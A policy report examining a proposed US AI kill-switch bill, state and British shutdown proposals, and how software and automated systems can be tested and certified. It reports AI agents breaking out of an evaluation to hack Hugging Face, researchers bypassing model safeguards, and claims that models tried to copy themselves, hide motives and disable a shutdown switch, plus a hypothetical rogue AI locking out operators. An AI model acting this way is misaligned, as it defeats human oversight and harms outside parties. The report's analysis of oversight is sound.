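The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules, and up to $20 million for each day it violated the emergency provisions. At $20 million a day, a company with the minimum annual revenue of $500 million would owe that entire amount after 25 days.

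However, the bill excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company whose shutdown failed in an emergency could argue that it owed nothing because it had repaired the fault within a month. The bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown beforehand, so the company might well discover the defect only during an emergency. An annual drill in front of an outside examiner would solve much of this problem and provide the independent testing that the appliance proposal calls for.

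At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress convened on 3 January, because bills not passed by then lapse. Its prospects may improve next year. Lieu will then hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, and expects their majority to bring more votes on AI legislation, as Saxena reported in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (2026).

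### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They say in their announcement that the bill addresses the problems behind that incident, but the exclusion for testing makes this doubtful.

OpenAI said that the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation" of its models' hacking abilities, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, which an agent has clearly left once it reaches another company's computers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still running and that the exclusion applied.

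It is also unclear whether the bill covers models that a company has not released. The agents used both an OpenAI model that was already on sale and one that was not. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. But the bill puts that condition in its definition of the company, so a company that sells one powerful model might also have duties for its unreleased models.

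Lawmakers could settle both points in a sentence or two by stating that unreleased models count and that the exclusion ends once a system affects computers outside the test. Even then, an order would have come too late, because Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Better containment of the test could have prevented the break-in, which supports the view in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) that hype about the incident pushes regulators toward the wrong remedies.

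### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

A month before the bill, the US government in effect switched off two AI models without a kill-switch law. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Under US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States.

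Anthropic said that the department acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, a model meant for general use, and could get it to find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. According to Roll Call, Anthropic said it suspended access for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic made the models available again.

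If the government was concerned about one method of bypassing the safeguards, blocking that pattern of use would have suited the problem better than a ban based on nationality. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to block specific patterns of use.

The June case probably falls outside the bill's emergency power, though. Researchers who get a model to ignore its safeguards and then report it have not caused any deaths or damage, and the model has not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. The loss-of-control clause mentions systems that alter their own safety restrictions, but in this case people bypassed the restrictions. Lieu's office calls the use of export law awkward and presents the bill as the remedy. But officials facing the same problem again would have to go back to export law unless the Secretary read the clause broadly.

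### California and Britain

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a model that would cost more than $100 million and use an exceptionally large amount of computation, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the machines their customers were using.

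Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their cost and size, although a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The objection about cost also applies to the $100 million test in H.R. 9917. The usual answer is that cost is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, and that a cost test spares small companies.

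Newsom has since changed course on the off switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes his September 2026 order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They have no legal force yet.

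| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | H.R. 9917 (pending) | California's recommendations (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials order a shutdown? | Only by asking a court | Yes, after a covered incident | Yes, in an emergency |
| Who would check the company beforehand? | An independent auditor, every year | Nobody | An independent body, during training, development and use |
| Would the duty extend to computing providers? | Yes, for large clusters | Not unless they also offer a covered model | Not stated |

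California's recommendations come closest to the appliance proposal, because they combine an off switch with an outside test of it. Congress could limit how much a state adds. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill that covers audits, would have barred states from imposing some new duties on AI developers.

In Britain, supporters of a kill switch proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in 2026. The bill extends cyber-security rules to large data centres, so it was a natural place for a power to stop the computers that run AI. Hale reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) that the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The title's warning refers to systems "created in the US", and a British order could stop a model in a British data centre but not prevent an American company from running the same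 model in the United States. That limit matters less if an agent is doing damage from British servers, which an American order might be slow to reach.

### Can anyone count on a shutdown today?

Supporters of H.R. 9917 point to a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. President Donald Trump has sounded more confident, saying that we "always have something to stop them", as quoted by Scribner (2026) in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Steinhauser's claim is right about American law, since Perez found no American AI law that lets anyone halt a running system. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk uses, not powerful models as such.

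The companies can usually stop their models already, as Anthropic did in June, so it is reasonable to ask what a law would add. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes and expects companies that have them to win more customers. If he is right, the market will reward companies for building these controls even without a law. A better argument for a legal duty is that outsiders have little influence through the market over another company's precautions. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer for the agents that attacked it.

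Connor Leahy runs the American branch of ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. He says the government must be able to shut down AI systems that threaten national security. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The office describes the poll as being about what companies must be able to do, so it may not show the same support for letting officials order a shutdown.

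Officials have few alternatives if a company can't or won't shut down its AI system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether the US government could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. Officials would realistically have to find the computers and then go through the courts. Even if the power were cut, backup generators or batteries might keep the computers running, as on-site power did in two recent cases when data centres lost grid power.

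Those findings strengthen the case for requiring companies to prepare a shutdown in advance. They also support Colgan and colleagues' criticism that the current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

### Misuse by the government

A government with the power to stop a widely used model could threaten a company for reasons unrelated to safety. H.R. 9917 leaves room for such threats because it defines loss of control loosely, the order takes effect at once, and the first appeal goes to the official who issued it. An appeals court could overturn the order later, but by then the company might have lost its customers. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would use such a switch, what it would stop and when its use would be justified.

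The best reply is the June directive, which shows that officials can already take a model off the market under an export law that exempts most decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. H.R. 9917 would at least require a stated kind of incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it would provide a right to go to court. A specific power with limits may be safer than a general one that officials stretch to fit the situation.

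This reply has a weakness, because officials could still use export law whenever they found the bill's conditions inconvenient. To restrain the government, Congress would have to make the bill's procedure the only way to halt a model on safety grounds. It could also let an emergency order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

### A target for attackers

Someone who wanted to disrupt a country's businesses might try to trigger the shutdown of a model that thousands of them use. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article by lawyers and technologists, argues that a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without solving the problem its supporters worry about. The article recommends rigorous testing and secure, resilient design instead.

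Much of this risk exists without the bill, because companies that host AI models already need some way to take them offline. H.R. 9917 would not give the government a direct connection to the models, so an attacker would have to break into the company or deceive its staff with a false order. Requiring two employees to approve a shutdown, and to confirm any order through a separate channel, would make both attacks harder. A switch that officials could operate remotely would be a much more attractive target.

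The article also describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A shutdown that depended on those passwords would fail. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes how people can interrupt an AI system at several levels, from its software to its network connections and chips. Different companies may control different levels, so a network operator could cut off a model whose developer had lost control of it. H.R. 9917 places its duties on companies that offer the model and largely ignores those that control the other levels. SB 1047 was stronger in this respect because it also covered computing clusters.

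### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown can harm people who have nothing to do with the incident that prompted it. A hospital may be scheduling operations with the same model that a criminal is using to write malware. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity.

This is the safe-state problem on a national scale so, similarly, the company should stop as little as it can, and dependent services should have a fallback. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an intervention can range from blocking one internet address or disconnecting one chip to cutting off a data centre. They would have officials establish the source of the incident, the least disruptive effective measure, who controls it, and how to check that it worked.

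Officials may have to combine several broad measures when small ones are not enough, for example if an agent has escaped without its operator noticing. H.R. 9917 directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but does not require hospitals or power companies to keep a backup. They need one even if no shutdown is ordered, since a model can also fail because of a fire, a cyberattack or its developer's bankruptcy.

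### Copies that no order can recall

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run a copy. An order to the developer doesn't affect those copies, or copies run from stolen weights. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider how companies release their weights when deciding what the law covers, but neither that bill nor SB 1047 requires developers to stop copies they don't control.

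Rep. Ted Lieu replies in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, that advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private, are already hacking other companies. A switch that works only on those models would still have been relevant to the incidents that prompted the bill.

That reply will weaken if downloadable models become able to do the same things. Cloud providers could still stop copies running on their machines, once somebody had identified them, but not copies on private computers. The only dependable way to control those is for the developer not to publish the weights in the first place.

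## What can a testing laboratory establish about software?

An off switch limits the damage after something has gone wrong, and it cannot stop a model that strangers have already downloaded. The other half of the proposal, independent testing before sale, could catch some faults before they hurt anyone, but a laboratory learns much less from testing a program than from testing a kettle.

### Faults that were there from the start

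A kettle is usually dangerous because a part has worn out or the factory assembled it badly. A laboratory can boil it thousands of times and see which parts fail. Kettles also behave predictably between test points, so one that is safe at 220 volts and at 240 is almost certainly safe at 230.

Software doesn't wear out, and its errors are there from the start. Similar inputs can give very different results. A tester who typed slowly would have missed the Therac-25's fault, because it appeared only when the operator corrected an entry quickly.

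A tester also cannot try every possible input. A program that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion of them, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years.

Then the maker releases an update, and the customer is running a program that the laboratory has never seen.

### How many trials are enough?

Nobody can test every input, so a laboratory has to test a sample and work out what it can conclude if it finds no failures. Suppose a system fails with probability F on each trial.

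1. The chance that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − F.
2. The chance that it gets through n independent trials is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is small.
3. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below F, the tester needs a run of successes so long that a system with rate F would manage it with a probability of only 1 − C.
4. Setting e^(−nF) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the number of trials.

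n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ F

To show with 95% confidence that a product fails less than once in a given number of uses, a laboratory needs about three times that number of trials without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. For a door lock claimed to fail less than once in 1,000 uses, that means 3,000 trials. A machine that tries the lock every five seconds would finish in just over four hours.

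The formula depends on three assumptions that are harder to satisfy with software. The trials must resemble real use, including how often each kind of input occurs, because running one input 3,000 times teaches the tester nothing after the first run. The program must stay the same throughout. And someone has to notice each failure, which is easy with a jammed lock but harder with a trading program that loses a little money on each order.

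Very low failure rates put the method out of reach. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock showed this for driverless cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death:

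3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

A single death during the test makes it much longer. The table extends the calculation, treating deaths as independent random events.

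| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven roughly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It had logged 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It was driving millions of miles a week, so the total must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

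That doesn't mean Waymo has passed the test, because it counts deaths together with serious injuries and doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough in its service areas to compare deaths statistically.

The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of street. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The reduction is 82% for crashes causing any injury. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the data.

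The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found a smaller but still large advantage in its independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and crashes too minor for a human driver to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but the sample there was small.

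IIHS could not do the same for any other company, because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and outsiders need both to calculate a crash rate. A law that relied on road experience would have to make companies disclose their mileage as well as their crashes.

The average can also hide a particular weakness. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it had driven relatively little, so its excellent record on city streets did not reveal a fault that appeared on freeways. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had entered one such closure on Highway 101. There were no injuries or collisions. According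 to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then stopped using freeways in every market, its second halt on California freeways that year.

Waymo's figures also combine results from many versions of its software. That is fair for assessing whether the service has made roads safer, but a laboratory has to judge the version about to go on sale.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, which a researcher posted to a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, suggests a more realistic use of mileage. Developers already have some confidence in a car before the test driving, so they can ask how much the driving adds to it. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than the average driver, but see a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it twice as dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the flaw falls to about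 1.4%. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance of the flaw would still put it at 11%.

The answer therefore depends heavily on what justified the 90%. Engineers can justify it before the miles are driven in three main ways: by following a strict process, arguing a safety case or proving properties of the code.

### Judging how engineers wrote the code

The aviation industry long ago gave up on proving software safe by testing alone. Regulators want a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft.

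Aviation regulators look at how the maker developed the software. DO-178C, the standard they accept for this, sets five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and people other than the programmer must check many of them. Boeing put MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, in the "major" hazard class, which corresponds to level C.

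Engineers have to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and every piece of code back to a requirement. A review like this would probably have found Power Peg, the disused function that ruined Knight Capital, because no current requirement called for it.

Second, at level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the engine is idling. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

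IEC 61508, the industrial standard that defines safety integrity levels, similarly grades techniques for each level from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". It also expects the assessor to be more independent when the danger is greater, ranging from a separate person to a separate organisation.

An assessor can confirm that a company followed such a standard, because the work leaves records. This shows that the engineers were careful, and careful engineers usually make fewer mistakes. But there is little public data showing that software written to a given level of the standard achieves the failure rate assigned to that level.

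### UL 4600 and the argument for a driverless car

Process standards work best when engineers can write down in advance everything the software should do, which nobody can do for city driving. UL 4600, UL's 2020 standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, calls for a safety case instead.

A safety case begins with a broad claim, for example that a driverless taxi can carry passengers in Phoenix without unreasonable risk. The developer divides it into narrower claims, such as that the car will detect a pedestrian at night in time to stop. Each narrower claim needs evidence, perhaps from track tests, simulations and road logs. Each also rests on assumptions, such as that the sensors are clean, and the developer has to show what happens when they are dirty.

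UL 4600 sets no road test and no pass mark, and leaves the developer to define and defend an acceptable level of risk. What it does provide is long lists of topics that the argument has to address. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) calls them "prompt lists". They cover, among other things:

- hazards and how the developer assessed them
- passengers, pedestrians and other people near the vehicle
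- sensors, machine learning and driving decisions
- software engineering, faults and backup systems
- data and network connections
- testing, including whether the test tools themselves are reliable
- maintenance, updates and monitoring after release

The developer must address some of the prompts but may set others aside with a stated reason. The lists also include common mistakes, so that each new company does not have to discover them for itself.

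After the developer reviews its own work, an independent assessor checks whether the safety case covers what UL 4600 requires and whether the evidence supports the case. The assessor may work for the developer, so the value of this check depends partly on who pays for it.

The third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023 and still current, added driverless lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The second edition had already introduced something close to an off switch by requiring that an occupant or authorised operator be able to get out safely on demand, without conditions (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2022).

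Companies get no certificate for conforming to UL 4600, so it is hard to say how many use it. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in Texas, drew on the standard for its safety case. Waymo also uses a safety case to judge each new release, but developers can write one without following UL's lists.

Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, has given several reasons for not including a road test. A driving examiner who passes a teenager has seen half an hour of ordinary driving and assumes that a human being will cope sensibly with, say, a mattress in the road, but no one can assume that of a computer. Because most of the danger comes from a very large number of rare events, any fixed test would miss nearly all of them, and developers could tune their cars to pass it. The test might also go out of date before the committee had finished writing it.

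Critics object that this certifies an argument rather than a car, and they have a serious precedent. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In 2009 an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the main dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they looked for evidence to confirm this.

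UL's lists make it harder to overlook a known danger, but an assessor who only reads documents could still approve a well-written case for an unsafe car. A law could reduce that risk by requiring the assessor to choose several important claims and test them independently. For a car about to start using freeways, an obvious claim to test would be that it recognises a closed lane.

UL 4600 also expects the developer to keep checking its claims after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit that shows when a claim is no longer true. If a safety case said that the cars would enter a closed construction zone less than once in ten million miles, three cars entering one closed zone would be strong evidence against that claim, even if nobody was injured.

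### Proofs about 123 software libraries

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, which no amount of testing can do. An engineer writes down a property, such as "the gas valve never stays open for more than five seconds without a flame". A proof then shows that the property follows from the code, and a separate program checks each step of the proof.

Until recently, proving that software meets its specification was too expensive for nearly everyone. Proving the core of seL4, a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In May 2026, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* still described proved software as rare in commercial use because of the cost.

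AI has since changed this considerably. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that other programs use. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

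The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with random inputs to find crashes. Each of its test programs feeds data into a library through a particular entry point. Claude turned these tests, which could show only that millions of inputs hadn't caused a crash, into theorems that no input up to a certain size could cause one. Some of the libraries had bugs that years of random testing had missed, and Claude had to fix these before it could complete the proofs.

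A computer checks the proof's 180 million lines, which are too many for anyone to read. A laboratory could run the same check without trusting the maker or the AI that wrote the proof. Its experts could then spend their time reading the theorem itself, which is short, and judging whether it establishes anything useful about safety.

The theorems in this project are fairly narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 entry points and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A decompression library could satisfy these theorems and still return the wrong file. The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, so they don't rule out timing faults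 between tasks running at once.

Every proof about a program also depends on underlying software that the proof may not cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes used random inputs to test a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been proved correct. The tests exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the proof was written in. The theorem was still true, but a program built on that runtime could fail.

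With automated control systems, a proof may also cover the wrong property. A proof could have shown that MCAS always pushed the nose down when its one sensor gave a high reading. It would have been correct but useless, because the danger was that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

Still, proofs can already help with software of this kind. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote their own specifications for three existing programs and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work, finding bugs in a drone's autopilot in the process. A certifier could reasonably start to ask for proof where engineers can state the requirement exactly, as they can for a gas valve, a position limit or a stop command.

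### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Much of a driverless car's behaviour comes from neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. The result is millions or billions of numbers, which contain no written rule, such as "stop for a pedestrian", that a reviewer could check.

The methods used to test ordinary software are much less effective for neural networks. The program that runs a network mainly multiplies and adds, so a few tests can execute every line of it regardless of what the network has learned. Engineers also can't trace a requirement to particular learned numbers. IEC 61508 is cautious about AI too, and recommends against using it to correct faults in anything above the standard's lowest safety level.

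It is possible to prove that a small neural network has certain properties. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University did this for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks had 300 artificial neurons each. The inputs were a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so the researchers could state exactly what the networks should do. Nobody can state this exactly for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, because there is no mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

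A laboratory can still examine what surrounds the network. UL 4600 covers machine learning and how the vehicle senses its environment, and an assessor can check, for example, whether the training images included wheelchair users and heavy rain. The UL 3115 evaluations for UL Solutions' first AI certificates covered safeguards for human oversight, which are much easier to test than the model. If an AI agent controls a building's heating, an examiner can make it request 60°C and see whether a separate, conventional program blocks the request.

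The laboratory can also test the network on situations its developer has not seen. If the laboratory keeps the situations secret and replaces them regularly, the developer cannot simply train the network to pass. Under the formula, 3,000 tests in representative situations without a failure would still support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

### When should an update reopen the certificate?

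Makers would delay repairs, including urgent security patches, if every update cancelled a certificate, but a certificate that remained valid through all updates would soon describe an outdated version of the product.

The size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect on safety. When Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser further, it may have changed only one number, but the software became far more dangerous. Redesigning a screen menu could alter thousands of lines of code without affecting anyone's safety.

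A better test is whether the change could make any claim in the original assessment false. The table suggests how this might work.

| Update | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Corrected wording in a menu | The maker runs its usual tests and records the new version |
| Urgent security patch | The maker releases it at once, and the laboratory checks the stop and other safety functions soon afterwards |
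| Higher limit on speed, force or spending | The laboratory repeats the hazard analysis and the fault tests before release |
| Retrained neural network | The laboratory runs its full set of situations again, including the secret ones |
| Permission to work somewhere new, such as freeways | The maker extends the safety case, and the laboratory tests the new claims |

Software needs the full set of tests after retraining, because retraining can change any part of its behaviour. A car that has learned to handle construction zones better may have become slightly worse at handling cyclists. Most of the tests can run in simulation, though, so repeating them costs far less than the first assessment.

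Medical-device regulators can approve some changes in advance. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the maker of an AI device tells the US Food and Drug Administration which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Both work only for changes that somebody foresaw, and the plan has to set numerical limits. Boeing's change to MCAS would have passed under a plan that allowed "adjustments to stabiliser movement", but not under one that capped each movement at the original 0.6 degrees.

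Road experience can add to the evidence for a new version, but how quickly depends on how common the harm is. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need about 69 weeks without a death to reach 275 million miles, and the software would probably have changed several times by then. Crashes that cause serious injury or death are more common, at about 0.21 per million miles for human drivers in Waymo's comparison. Showing that a new version does better than that takes about 14 million miles without such a crash, or less than four weeks. A certifier could therefore approve an important update provisionally, for part of the fleet, and confirm it once those miles are complete.

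## Who must be certified today, and can paid testers be trusted?

Whether a maker needs outside approval for an automated control system depends on the product and where it is sold. An insulin pump that sets its own doses needs approval in both the European Union and the United States. A new type of car needs it in the EU but not in the United States, and a trading program needs it in neither.

| System | European Union | United States |
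|---|---|---|
| Airliner's flight software | Aviation regulator | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's own employees |
| Car that steers itself | National approval authority | The maker certifies its own cars |
| Insulin pump that sets its own doses | Notified body | Food and Drug Administration |
| Factory safety part that learns | Notified body, from 20 January 2027 | No federal approval of what it has learned |
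| Trading program | The firm checks its own | The firm checks its own |
| AI agent working online | Usually nobody | Nobody |

### Cars and insulin pumps

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the EU until a national authority has approved it. The authority, or a testing company it has appointed, examines the design and tests sample vehicles. The approval then covers every car of that type throughout the EU.

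American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes those standards, tests some cars after they go on sale and can order a recall, but it has no driving test for software. States can add their own conditions. California requires a permit to run driverless cars, which is how its Department of Motor Vehicles could bar Waymo from freeways.

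Software can defeat an outside test by recognising it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The cars passed in Europe and in the United States, where cars need government approval for emissions but not for safety. Researchers at West Virginia University began to expose the deception in 2014, when they measured the exhaust on the road. EU countries must now also check at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 newly registered.

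An insulin pump that sets its own doses needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The FDA mostly reviews the maker's evidence and does not run the pump in its own laboratory. In the EU, a notified body reviews the evidence and inspects the maker's quality system. EU rules let makers declare compliance themselves only for the simplest medical devices.

### Factory safety parts that learn

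The EU's new machinery regulation lets most makers assess their own machines, but six categories on its strictest list always need assessment by a notified body. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such a system built in. These two categories cover a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people near a press, but not a light curtain that stops the press when a hand breaks the beam. The wording is ambiguous about systems that learned before sale and have not changed since.

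In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, makers should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

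The change kept the duty to use a notified body. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendments to the machinery regulation, which add AI safety requirements but do not change the list of products that need outside approval. A maker of a self-learning safety part will therefore need a notified body from January 2027, although the detailed AI requirements may arrive more than a year later.

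Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to that gap. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The forklift also keeps no record that could explain the failure. Makers may follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee. The machinery regulation's rule on recording safety decisions partly addresses their concern about records.

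They also worry that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a "safety component" until it leaves out systems such as AI-supported braking. The 2026 amendments exclude software meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance, and the maker's stated purpose counts in deciding what the software is meant for. But a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people, so a maker could not escape the rules just by calling emergency braking a convenience.

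### Article 43: makers assess most high-risk AI themselves

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system used in hiring, credit, education or the courts checks its own quality system and technical file, and no outsider examines the system before sale. The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies and applies the CE mark.

Among the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can require a notified body. Their provider must use one unless it has fully followed official EU standards or specifications, in which case it may assess the system itself. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual procedure, so a notified body is involved if the product itself needs one.

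Appliance makers in the EU also declare their own compliance, so the AI Act follows a familiar pattern. But appliance standards specify tests that anyone can repeat, such as heating a pan of oil for 30 minutes. The EU cited late technical standards as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules. Until those standards exist, providers will judge their own systems against broad legal language.

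The 2026 amendments also created an unusual arrangement for some systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of them needs outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body, but the provider still pays that body directly. This will probably affect few systems, because most high-risk AI does not need outside assessment.

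### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

In most outside testing, the company that makes the product chooses and pays the tester. A tester that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient competitor, even if its contracts set fees that do not depend on the result.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a way to fix this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

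The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half carried on under the old system, and the rest had an auditor under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover an honest audit and a modest profit.
3. A separate team went back to some of the factories soon after the auditor's visit and repeated the measurements.
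4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, tiny particles of soot and dust. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as we would expect if auditors were falsifying them so that factories would pass.

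Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new rules. The false reports therefore came more from the incentives than from a few dishonest firms.

The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a moderate effect. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

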